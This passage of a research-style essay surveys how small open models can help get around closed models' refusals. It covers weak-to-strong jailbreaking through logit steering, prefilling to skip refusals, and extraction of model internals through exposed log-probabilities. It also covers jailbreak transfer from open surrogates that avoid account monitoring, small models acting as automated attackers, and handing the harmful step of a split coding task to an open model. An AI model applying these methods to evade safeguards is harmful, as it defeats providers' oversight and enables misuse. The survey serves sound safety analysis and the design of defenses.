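Steering can also remove refusals, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed on open models in *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat answered 0.2% of a standard set of harmful requests before steering and 99.2% after. With a 1.3-billion-parameter helper, the figure was 74%.

The right comparison is again with the small model alone. The 7B model whose refusals the researchers had removed already answered 96.5% of the requests, so the large model raised the success rate by less than 3 percentage points. Any uplift was in the content of the answers. An automated grader gave them an average harm score of 3.90, against 3.36 for the small model alone. On a second set of requests the difference was larger, 4.30 against 3.14.

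Those scores are evidence that the large model contributed something, but they don't show how much it would help anyone. The grader rated how harmful an answer seemed and didn't test whether it was correct.

Steering also gave the researchers no access they didn't already have. They could have fine-tuned the 70B model's refusals away, and steering mainly makes that unnecessary. Steering would matter much more on a closed system, where users can't fine-tune the refusals away. Zhao and colleagues left that case for later work and called it "theoretically feasible but unverified".

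A related form of steering, though not proxy-tuning itself, has now been tested on a closed model. *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that it outperformed four other attacks on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### What the method needs from the large model

Proxy-tuning has two technical requirements, and the first is access to the large model's logits. Log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) also work, because they differ from the logits by the same amount for every token, which doesn't change the result. But the user needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a service returns only the top few, a token that the small models strongly favor may be missing, and the user can't calculate its new score.

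The user also has to choose each token and have the large model continue from there. This is easy on their own machine, but a provider may offer only complete answers. Liu and colleagues tried the method on the closed GPT-3.5, but only for multiple-choice questions with one-token answers.

The second requirement is a shared vocabulary. The formula combines the three models' scores for each token, so the models must divide text into the same tokens. If one model has a single token for "saltwater" and another builds it from "salt" and "water", their scores don't correspond. Models from the same family usually share a vocabulary, which is why many experiments pair Llama with Llama or Qwen with Qwen. OpenAI published GPT-4's vocabulary but not its weights, so an outsider could in principle train a small model that uses the same vocabulary.

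Researchers have also found ways to combine models that have different vocabularies. Zhang and colleagues matched each token to the most similarly spelled token in the other vocabulary. With this mapping, their small Qwen helper improved the math scores of large models from three other families by as much as 25.9 points.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a more exact solution in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. Computers store text as bytes, which have the same 256 possible values for every model. An ordinary English letter takes one byte. Their method finds the probability of each possible next byte by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin with it. If "stove" has a probability of 50%, "sink" 20% and "hob" 30%, the next byte is "s" with a probability of 70% and "h" with 30%. Once all the models predict bytes, the proxy-tuning formula works as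 before.

The text so far may stop in the middle of a token, which is the difficult part. After "sto", the model might be partway through "stove" or "stool", or it might have finished a shorter token and be about to start another. The method tracks every way to split the text into tokens that the model's vocabulary rules allow. Only the last few characters are ambiguous, so the list of splits stays short. Generation is slower because the software chooses one character at a time, and an English token averages about four and a half characters.

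Hayase and colleagues tested this by steering Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, which come from a different developer and use a different vocabulary. On grade-school math, the large model scored 55.3 alone, the tuned small model 51.9, and the combination 76.6. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the scores were 27.8, 35.2 and 59.5. On open-ended instruction following, the combination only matched the small model.

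Combining the models gained 21 and 24 points over the better one, a large uplift for a helper of only 1 billion parameters. Part of the reason is that Llama 3.1 8B was untuned. MMLU questions have four options, so its score of 27.8 is barely better than guessing, and it almost certainly had more knowledge than that test format revealed, which the helper made usable. A closed model that refuses a request also has knowledge missing from its answers, but a user could extract it this way only if the provider returned the token probabilities, which the byte-level method needs as the original did.

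## Guided decoding and what closed interfaces allow

Guided decoding steers a model's output during generation, without changing the model's weights. Proxy-tuning is the most demanding form, because it needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. Other forms need less, so how far a small open model can steer a closed one depends mainly on what the provider's interface offers. OpenAI and Anthropic have removed several of the relevant features from their strongest models.

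### What each form needs

Suppose a kettle company wants a closed model to answer its customers in plain language, and has tuned a small open model on its past replies. The small model could influence every word of the closed model's answers if the provider returned every logit and let the company choose each token. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no commercial service that returned all the logits.

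Some services returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A small model can rerank the tokens on that list but can't add to it. If the closed model's top five are "utilize", "employ", "use", "operate" and "apply", the small model can promote "use" but not "try".

A logit bias is a number that the user sends and the provider's software adds to the logit of a chosen token. OpenAI's interface accepted biases for up to 300 tokens, each between −100 and 100. A bias of 100 makes a token almost certain to appear, and −100 makes it practically impossible. The same biases apply throughout an answer, but proxy-tuning needs new adjustments at every token. Logit biases are therefore better suited to blocking particular words, such as a competitor's name, than to changing the style of the replies.

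Some services let the user prefill the answer by writing its opening words, which the model then continues. An opening such as "Put simply," makes a plain explanation more likely. Prefilling also matters for safety, because models usually refuse in the first few words of an answer, and the user has already written those words.

A required output format restricts how an answer is structured. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields an answer must contain. The kettle company could require "product" and "price" fields in every reply, but the model would still determine their contents.

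The last option needs only finished answers. The company asks the same question eight times, and its small model picks the plainest reply. If one reply in four is plain enough, there is a 90% chance that at least one of the eight will be. The small model acts only after the closed one has finished, so this isn't strictly guided decoding, but it can serve the same purpose. A provider can't withdraw this option while still selling answers.

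### Steering GPT-3.5 with five numbers

Liu and colleagues ran the one documented case of ordinary proxy-tuning on a closed model, although a refined version has also been run on Alibaba's Qwen-Plus. They tried to update the news knowledge of GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. OpenAI's interface gave them the log-probabilities of only the top five tokens. It also started a new reply with every request, so they couldn't build up an answer one token at a time.

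The researchers worked around both limits by using multiple-choice questions. The test had 3,531 questions about news from June 2022 to December 2023, each with four options, so the only tokens that mattered were A, B, C and D. They left out the only 1.8% of questions for which none of these letters was in the top five tokens. Because the answers were single letters, it also didn't matter that GPT-3.5 and the small models divide text into tokens differently.

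The small models were two copies of Llama 2 7B, one of them trained further on news articles. The method adjusted GPT-3.5's score for each letter by the difference between the two small models' scores for that letter.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, as released | 28.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on the news | 37.2% |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 54.2% |
| GPT-3.5, steered | 56.5% |

The combined uplift was small, at 2.3 percentage points, but very unlikely to be due to chance. Both small models were much worse than GPT-3.5 on these questions, so it is interesting that the difference between them still contained something GPT-3.5 lacked.

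The setup favored the method. Liu and colleagues found the training articles by searching for each test question and keeping ten results, and they call the resulting model an "oracle". A model trained on general news would probably have helped less. Someone with those articles could also have pasted them into the question, the usual way to give a model recent information, but the experiment didn't compare the two approaches.

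The test is also weak evidence about misuse. The small model supplied the facts, while someone misusing a closed system would want the closed system's knowledge and the small model's compliance. The test didn't involve overcoming refusals, and a one-letter answer provides little evidence about steering a long technical one.

### What the numbers gave away

In March 2024, two groups showed that log-probabilities and logit biases could be used to learn more about closed models than providers had intended. Carlini and colleagues used them to recover the entire final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20. They had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated the width of GPT-3.5's internal representation at about 4,096 numbers. Models of that width typically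 have around 7 billion parameters, though GPT-3.5 could have had many more if it was a mixture-of-experts model.

Both groups also showed that a customer with the two features could reconstruct the probability of every token in the vocabulary, but this took too many requests to be practical for proxy-tuning. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that each full set of probabilities from a model like GPT-3.5 would take about 25,000 requests, or 800 after a large one-off preparation. A 500-token answer needs 500 sets, which would take 12.5 million requests, or 400,000 after the preparation.

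The two papers reach different conclusions. Carlini and colleagues concentrate on defenses and their drawbacks. Removing the logit bias would stop their method but also remove a tool for controlling output and imitating fine-tuning, a point for which they cite Liu and colleagues. Replacing it with a list of banned tokens would preserve some of those uses. A provider could also refuse requests that combine log-probabilities with a logit bias, since extraction is ten times cheaper with both.

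Finlayson and colleagues favor keeping the features. They argue that knowing a model's width doesn't let a competitor copy the model, and that access to probabilities helps outsiders hold providers to account. Customers could detect an unannounced update and tell whether the provider had retrained the model or only changed its hidden instructions. They could also catch a company selling access to someone else's open model in breach of the model's license.

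Both papers make a convincing argument about width, but they are mainly about trade secrets. A provider worried about misuse has a separate reason to limit these features, and neither paper measures how much limiting them would reduce misuse.

### How the interfaces narrowed

OpenAI and Google both changed their services after Carlini and colleagues warned them. At OpenAI, the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, seems to have mattered more. Users in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* report that no OpenAI reasoning model has returned log-probabilities since o1-preview came out in September 2024.

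Log-probabilities then became partly available again. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got some from GPT-5.1, and a developer writing in *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get them reliably with reasoning turned off, unless the request also specified an output format. They are unavailable again with the current models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave them out of requests but doesn't mention the logit bias.

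According to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic has also withdrawn prefilling, control over temperature (how random the choice of tokens is) and forced tool use, in which a customer makes the model call a particular program instead of replying in text. The November notes on Claude Fable 5.2 don't announce the return of any of these features.

| Provider | Feature | Status | Date |
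|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Log-probabilities | Unsupported on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Temperature | Unsupported on GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Prefilled answers | Ended with Claude Opus 4.6; Fable 5 also rejects them | February and June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Temperature | Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 accept only the default | April and May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Forced tool use | Ended with Claude Fable 5.1; Opus 5.5 also rejects it | September 2026 |
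| Anthropic | Required output format | Available on Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 |
| Google | Log-probabilities | Rejected for Gemini 2.0 Flash through one interface; unclear for Gemini 4 | undated |

The evidence on Google is limited. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a developer, Jiri_Podivin, got an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A reply explained that Gemini didn't yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. Google's own interface may have behaved differently, and Gemini 4 is two generations newer.

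Some of these changes have reasons other than fear of outside steering. Anthropic says it ended forced tool use to protect quality. Its newest models always reason before they act, and a forced call would skip that step, so the model would reason inside the tool's input and make that input worse. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* directs developers who need a fixed format to structured outputs instead. Anthropic cites security for a different restriction, on editing earlier parts of a conversation that contains reasoning. Its *Preserved thinking* presents this restriction as a measure against distillation.

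### What ordinary users lose

Log-probabilities provide a measure of confidence from a single query. A program that sorts customers' emails can act on a label with a probability of 98% and send one with a probability of 55% to a person. The developer in *GPT-5.1/5.2* used them this way, and another, in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, asked whether anyone had another way to score confidence. A program can instead ask the same question ten times and count how often each label comes back, but that costs ten times as much and gives a coarser estimate.

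Without a logit bias, developers lose a simple way to keep unwanted words out of an answer. They can ask the model to avoid a word, but it may still use it. Structured outputs replace prefilling for enforcing a format, but not for setting a tone.

Outside auditors may find the loss of output probabilities the hardest to make up for. Probabilities can reveal even slight changes to a model, while an auditor comparing text samples has to separate real changes from ordinary randomness. Losing probabilities also makes customization harder. Liu and colleagues urged developers to share them "at a minimum", so that customers could adapt a model whose weights stayed private.

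### The same arithmetic as a defense

Providers can still read and adjust every logit of their own models, and they can use this to make refusals more likely. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) reports that when a jailbreak succeeds, the tokens that would begin a refusal are often still among the model's top candidates but have too little probability, so its defense raises the probability of those tokens.

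They fine-tuned a copy of the model to refuse harmful requests and ran it beside the original for the first two tokens of each answer. The software considers only tokens that both copies rank highly, and gives each one a new value:

new value = original + 3 × (safer copy − original)

Here "original" and "safer copy" are the probabilities that the two models give the token. Suppose the original gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 10%, while the safer copy gives them 45% and 30%. The new values are 15% for "Sure" and 70% for "Sorry". If these are the only two candidates, rescaling the values to add up to 100% gives "Sure" 18% and "Sorry" 82%. After two tokens the original model continues alone, so the method adds little computation.

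The researchers tested this on five open models. On Vicuna 7B, which had weak safety training, six jailbreaks succeeded between 40% and 100% of the time without the defense and between 0% and 9% with it. The defense lowered the model's score on a general helpfulness test by about 1% and increased the time to generate each token by 7%. Llama 2 7B was safer to begin with, and the defense reduced its highest attack success rate from 32% to 4% and its helpfulness score by about 5%.

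These rates may be too optimistic, because the scoring counted any answer containing a stock refusal phrase as a refusal. Xu and colleagues found that in 31 of 250 responses the model refused at first and then complied. But GPT-4's harmfulness ratings also fell sharply. For Vicuna under the six attacks, the average ratings fell from between 3.6 and 4.9 to between 1.1 and 1.4, on a scale where 1 means harmless.

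Like filters, this defense protects a provider's own service but not released weights.

### What a user can do with text alone

A user who receives only text from a closed system can't proxy-tune it. They can still have a small model choose among its finished answers or, if the provider supports it, specify an output format.

Choosing among candidate answers can produce uplift on permitted tasks if the small model recognizes a good answer more reliably than it could write one. With code, for example, it can run each version and keep the one that works. When neither model has such a simple test, the gain depends on the small model's judgment, which is likely to be worst on the specialized questions where the closed system could help most.

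For forbidden tasks, having the small model choose among the closed system's answers adds very little. If all eight answers are refusals, there is nothing useful to pick. If the closed system occasionally complies, asking repeatedly will eventually produce an answer, but the user could find it by reading the replies, so the small model only saves some time. Every attempt also passes through the provider's filters and adds to the record used for account monitoring.

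This makes guided decoding an unpromising way to get forbidden help from the strongest OpenAI and Anthropic models, at least through their documented features. The same may not be true of other providers or older models. Wang and colleagues' controlled-decoding attack worked on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026, and older models can still have features that newer ones lack.

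## Attack transfer from open models to closed ones

Attack transfer occurs when an attack developed on one model also works on another. A user who receives only text from a closed system can develop an attack on an open model, where nobody limits or records their attempts, and then try it on the closed system. The open model serves as a surrogate for the closed one.

If attacks transferred reliably, a small open model could give uplift without writing any part of a harmful answer. Account monitoring would also be less useful, because the provider would record only the last few attempts.

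### Why a weakness might carry over, and why it might not

Companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may represent it similarly. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether this similarity predicts whether an attack on one model will work on another. They ran 10,329 attack prompts on 20 open models from three families and graded ten answers to each prompt.

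To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 ordinary instructions and looked at the numbers each model computed internally. For each instruction in each model, they listed its 100 "neighbors", the other instructions with the most similar numbers. The more their lists overlap, the more similar two models are. If two lists share 60 neighbors, they contain 140 different neighbors in total, and the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43.

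The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Transfer was never weak between highly similar models, but it varied between dissimilar ones. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similarity between models also seems to cause attacks to transfer. Angell and colleagues trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests, which raised their similarity, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that worked on the model they had trained then succeeded more often on the other. Training an open model on a closed system's ordinary answers might therefore make it a better surrogate for that system, though the experiment included only open models.

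In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's internal activity over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and called the difference between the averages the refusal direction. The further an attack moved the model's activity away from this direction, the more likely it was to work on requests other than the one it was made for. How similar the requests were in meaning mattered much less. Most of this evidence is about transfer between requests on a single model. The pattern also held for attacks carried from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 3B, but too few attacks worked in the opposite direction to tell whether it held there too.

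An attack may also exploit a chance effect of one model's training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect using 25 sets of training data. For each set, the researchers took three models from separate training runs and made two safety-trained versions of each, using the same examples in a different order. They tested the 150 models on 3,212 jailbreak prompts and measured how closely the prompts that worked on one model matched those that worked on another, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect agreement.

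| What the two models share | Correlation | Same attack template works best on both |
|---|---|---|
| One original training run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| The data, but not the run | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither | 0.779 | not reported |

Sharing a training run raised the correlation far more than sharing data did, but even the lowest correlation was fairly high. The tenth of prompts that worked most often on one model worked about 92% as often on a model trained separately on different data. Strong attacks seem to transfer widely, even though the exact ranking of attacks changes between models. These models shared a design and had at most 1 billion parameters, whereas a closed system is likely to have filters and to differ from its surrogate in size, design and safety training.

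### Results on closed systems since 2023

In the best-known demonstration, from 2023, Zou and colleagues developed attacks on the small open models Vicuna and Guanaco and tried them on closed models. The attacks succeeded over 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and over 45% on GPT-4 and Claude 1, according to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026). Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned it on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, which may have made it an unusually good surrogate for GPT-3.5.

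Transfer has since become much harder, at least for the older methods. Lian, Pan and colleagues compared attacks on two closed OpenAI models in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (May 2026). On GPT-4.1, a version of the 2023 method succeeded 31% of the time and the newest method 47%. On GPT-5, every earlier method they tested scored 0%, while their own two variants scored 1.67% and 18.67%.

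On GPT-4.1, plain requests with no attack succeeded 16% of the time, so the newest method added about 30 percentage points. A collection of human-written jailbreaks succeeded only 4% of the time, less often than plain requests. On GPT-5, plain requests never succeeded, so the full 18.67% success rate came from the attack.

Lian and colleagues report that the GPT-5 rate would have been higher without the provider's outer filters. They write that in many cases a separate filter stopped the model after it had begun a harmful answer. But according to the sample error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter, so the service may have blocked some requests before the model wrote anything. Either way, the attack could not be tuned against those filters, because the open model used to develop it didn't have them.

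A second study from 2026 found that attacks still transfer well to some closed models. In *ContextualJailbreak*, Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues (2026) developed attacks on the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and sent 40 of them unchanged to five closed models. The attacks succeeded 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

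GPT-5 resisted nearly everything in one study and failed 70% of the time in another, but the studies used different attacks and graders, and perhaps different filters. In the second study, Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues sent only the 40 attacks that had done the most harm on the open model, which raises the success rate. Like other attack success rates, neither rate measures whether the answers were correct or useful. The comparison between models within the second study is more informative, because every model received the same 40 attacks. The provider seems to matter a lot, and newer models aren't always safer. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so we can't infer much about the GPT-6 models from either rate.

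### How well small surrogates work

The 70% rate came from a surrogate too large to count as small. Results from small ones are weaker. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, mainly describe a defense, but they also measured how well attacks transferred from three undefended open models to three older closed ones:

| Surrogate | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
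| Qwen2.5 7B | 22% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 20% | 14% | 11% |
| Vicuna 13B | 1% | 2% | 3% |

These rates don't make a 7- or 8-billion-parameter surrogate look very useful, especially since the targets were neither new nor their providers' strongest models. *JailBound* (2026) used a somewhat larger surrogate, Qwen2.5 14B, against many targets. The OpenAI and Anthropic systems had some of the lowest transfer rates, Gemini models were in between, and several open models were the most vulnerable. *JailBound* also suggests that attacks fitted most aggressively to the surrogate may transfer less well, because they exploit details that other models don't share.

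Small surrogates can still be useful. The attack that reached 18.67% on GPT-5 relies on a helper model, and Lian and colleagues suggest using the 7- or 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. The Vicuna family did worst in the tests by Du and colleagues, so the method evidently matters at least as much as the surrogate. No study here ran one method on a small and a large surrogate from the same family and then tried both sets of attacks on a current closed system. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 70% rate on GPT-5 was due to the size of gpt-oss.

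An attack may transfer from model A to model B but not from B to A. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, offers some support for the idea that larger models are better sources of transferable attacks. It warns that access to advanced models puts weaker ones with poorer safeguards at greater risk. Its tests used both large and small sources, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 7B, and the method that transferred best succeeded about 43% of the time. But all the targets were open models of 3 to 27 billion parameters. Someone with a small model and a subscription to a strong closed one needs attacks that transfer in the opposite direction, from the weaker model to the stronger one.

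Other results don't fit a rule based on size. Ball and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5 3B than in the other direction, although the Llama model is smaller. In the tests by Du and colleagues, the largest surrogate did worst.

A model's resistance to attack may explain these results better than its size. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model was harder to break than the Qwen model. Du and colleagues' attack method worked on Llama 3 8B only 38% of the time, compared with 89% for Qwen2.5 7B and 81% for Vicuna 13B. Yet the attacks from Llama 3 8B had the highest average success on the closed models. An attack that overcomes strong refusals may depend less on the quirks of one model. This is a guess from a handful of models, and Vicuna is much older than the others.

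### A model and its fine-tuned variant

Du and colleagues conclude that attacks barely transfer between a model and a lightly fine-tuned variant of it. Attacks developed on each of their three open models never succeeded on that model's fine-tuned variant, while some attacks developed on the variants had a limited effect on the original models. This is the opposite of what we would expect if similar models share weaknesses, since a model and its fine-tuned variant should then share nearly all of them.

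That conclusion is too broad, because Du and colleagues fine-tuned the variants specifically to resist this kind of attack. Their defense worked, but ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to have the same effect.

Two other studies suggest that models keep some shared weaknesses after further training. In experiments by Chang and colleagues, almost exactly the same attacks worked on models that shared a training run but went through safety training separately. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the internal representations of Llama 2 7B Chat can be used to predict, with about 75% accuracy, which attacks will carry over to models fine-tuned from it. That figure measures the accuracy of the predictions, not how often the attacks succeed, but it indicates that the variants inherit some of the original's weaknesses.

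Attack transfer matters most when a company sells a service built on a public open model. Anyone can then download a model very similar to the one behind the service, and the company's own fine-tuning may not make the two much different. The leading closed systems are not known to be built on public models.

### Image attacks

Small surrogates work much better for attacks on images. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, made slight changes to photographs so that a model would mistake them for other pictures. Their surrogates were four image encoders, which turn a picture into lists of numbers, and a 1-billion-parameter model that reads both images and text. They tried the altered photographs on six closed models:

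| Closed model | Best earlier method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 72.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 62.5% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 72.4% | 76.5% |

An attack counts as a success here if the closed model describes an altered picture much as it describes the picture the attack is imitating. For example, if the aim is to make a photograph of a kettle pass for one of a bicycle, the closed model writes one sentence describing the altered kettle photograph and another describing the real bicycle photograph. A language model then rates how similar the two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and any rating above 0.5 is a success. Success doesn't depend on harmful answers, and all six models were willing to describe the pictures, so the attack didn't have to overcome a refusal.

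These rates therefore can't be compared with the text results. An altered image could mislead a closed model that checks photographs or guides a machine, which is a real danger, but it doesn't give anyone prohibited information. The experiment does show that encoders small enough to run on a workstation resemble the vision systems of much larger closed models closely enough to be useful surrogates.

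Images are also easier to attack than text. Lian and colleagues point out that pixel values can change in tiny steps, so a search can follow small improvements. Text changes by at least one token at a time.

### A small model as the author of attacks

A small model can also help by writing the attacks. It proposes a request, reads the closed system's reply and tries again. The two models don't need to share any weaknesses, but the small model has to be good at persuading or misleading the larger one. The attempts also go through the provider's filters and account monitoring, whereas practice on a surrogate leaves no record with the provider.

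Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how attack success depends on the ability of both the attacker and the target model. They removed the refusals from 22 open models so that these models would act as attackers. They then tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, over 150 of which had a closed reasoning model as the target. For each pair, they recorded the best result from four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts per request.

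An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Against any one target, though, success followed an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve. It was high when the attacker was clearly more capable than the target, fell steeply as that advantage shrank and reversed, and then leveled off near zero.

The curve uses log-odds instead of percentages. If a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score as a fraction and t is the target's, the capability gap is

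gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

and the success rate s for a typical target is given by

ln(s / (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Suppose the attacker scores 50% and the target 80%. The first logarithm is ln(1) = 0 and the second is ln(4) = 1.39, so the gap is −1.39. The right side of the second equation is then −3.19, which corresponds to a success rate of 4%. The same calculation gives these rates for other pairs:

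| | Target scores 50% | Target scores 80% | Target scores 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker scores 50% | 31% | 4% | 1% |
| Attacker scores 70% | 66% | 15% | 4% |
| Attacker scores 80% | 83% | 31% | 10% |

Success has already fallen to 31% when the two models are equal, though individual targets can differ a lot from this typical curve. At the widest gaps in the study, roughly the gap between scores of 21% and 90%, measured success was 20% or lower.

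A curve fitted only to targets from the open Qwen2.5 family also matched the results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI fairly well. Those closed models were all more capable than any attacker in the study, just as leading closed systems today are more capable than small models.

The curve is fairly reassuring about the threat small models pose to the strongest closed systems, but less so for closed systems that stay in service for years. A target's score is fixed once its provider stops updating it, while attackers score higher with each new generation of small models. Against a target that scores 80%, the expected success rate is 4% for an attacker that scores 50% and 31% for one that scores 80%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that providers retest deployed systems whenever someone releases a much stronger open model.

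Uplift also depends on what the user could do without the small model. Panfilov and colleagues assume that a human attacker is as capable as a model scoring 89.8%. Their curve predicts that such a person would succeed about 30% of the time against a target that scores 90%, while a small model scoring 70% would succeed 4% of the time. If that assumption is roughly right, a small model would mostly save a skilled attacker time, and the larger uplift would go to people who are unskilled at attacks or who want to make thousands of attempts.

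The curve's exact predictions may be unreliable for several reasons. MMLU-Pro scores are only a proxy for attacking skill, which correlated more strongly with results on the test's social-science questions than on its science and engineering questions. A model trained specifically to write attacks could be much better at it than its score suggests, although those built so far often do poorly against newer targets. The test may also miss much of the difference between the attacker and target when both score near the top.

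Safety training can also make a target more resistant to attack than its score would predict. Four early Llama models were far more resistant than predicted, although Llama 2 was also known for refusing harmless requests. Later Llama models were about as resistant as their scores would predict.

### Models from the same provider

Several companies with closed systems also release open models, including Google (Gemini and Gemma) and OpenAI (its GPT models and gpt-oss). A provider may use some of the same data, methods and safety rules for both, or train the small model on the large one's answers. If that makes the small model a better surrogate for developing attacks on the large one, its release could make the provider's own closed system easier to attack, more so than other companies' systems.

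The studies of open models give some reason to expect this. Angell and colleagues found that training a small Llama model on a larger one's answers barely changed how similar they were, probably because they were already close. But a provider's small model normally comes from a separate training run, and results from Chang and colleagues suggest that sharing only the data helps little. In *JailBound*, attacks from Qwen2.5 14B succeeded 36% to 57% of the time on five other Qwen2.5 models and 24% to 50% of the time on four Llama 3 models. These ranges overlap so much that model family explains only part of the difference.

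Only the gpt-oss experiment by Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues is relevant to a closed provider's own models, and it is hard to interpret. The attacks worked just as often on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on OpenAI's GPT-5, which is evidence against a strong family effect. They worked more often on GPT-4o mini, but that model is older and weaker. The experiment also had no unrelated surrogate for comparison, and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss isn't small.

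To test whether attacks transfer better between models from the same provider, researchers could use the same method to develop attacks on two small models of similar ability and resistance to attack, only one of them from the closed system's provider. If the related model's attacks did clearly better on that system but not on other companies' systems, the shared provider would be the likely reason. OpenAI's released 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss model would suit this test. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attacked that model with a 100% success rate, but the attacks they sent to closed systems all came from the larger gpt-oss model.

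## Dividing a task between an open model and a closed one

Some harmful tasks consist of a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A user can send the hard part to the closed system as an ordinary request and leave the easy part to an open model that doesn't refuse. Unlike a transferred jailbreak, this doesn't require the closed system to write anything its provider forbids.

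Jones and colleagues use the example of a program with a deliberately hidden security flaw. Writing a working program takes skill, but customers routinely ask closed systems to do it. Only adding the flaw is harmful, and that step takes less skill.

The method works through text alone, so withdrawing log-probabilities or prefilled answers doesn't prevent it. But it helps only people who couldn't do the harmful part themselves, since a competent programmer could add the flaw by hand. Jones and colleagues argue that the open model matters when someone wants to automate the work, or when no human could do it.

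### The vulnerable-code experiment

To test the idea, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus write 100 programming tasks and list three possible flaws for each, which gave 300 cases. They paired each of three closed Claude 3 models with each of five open models. The closed model wrote the program from a prompt that didn't mention the flaw, and the open model then edited it. GPT-4 judged the results, and a case counted as a success only if the program worked and contained the flaw.

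There were two controls. Each model tried to produce the flawed program in one request, and each model also did both steps itself.

| Open model | Alone, one request | Alone, both steps | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 42.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 49.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 31.3% |

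Claude 3 Opus scored 0% in both controls because it refused. Every pair in the table therefore did better than either of its members, by 4 to 39 points.

The gain came from Claude's programs, as the Llama 2 70B results show most clearly. The model succeeded 3.3% of the time when it edited its own programs and 42.7% of the time when it edited Claude's. Splitting the task did not help by itself, since Mistral 7B and Mixtral did worse when they handled both steps than when they tried the whole task at once.

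The pairs could also succeed with a weaker closed model. With Claude 3 Haiku, the least capable of the three, Mistral 7B reached 42.0% and Llama 2 70B reached 39.0%.

### Size and marginal contribution

When paired with Claude 3 Opus, Mistral 7B did at least as well as Llama 2 70B, a model ten times its size, though the 7-point difference between the two pairs could be chance. Mistral 7B also clearly beat Mixtral, a larger model from the same company. In the Llama family, the 7B model beat the 13B one.

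Refusals probably explain the Llama result. When paired with Opus, the 7B model refused 45% of the time, the 13B model 84% and the 70B model under 2%. Among the cases they attempted, the success rates come to about 18% for the 7B model, 25% for the 13B and 43% for the 70B, rising with model size. This calculation assumes that the refused cases were no harder than the rest, and the refusal count was crude because it included any answer that didn't begin with code. Still, users can fine-tune refusals away, so the 13B model's low score is a poor measure of what it could contribute. Mixtral refused nothing, so refusals don't explain its result.

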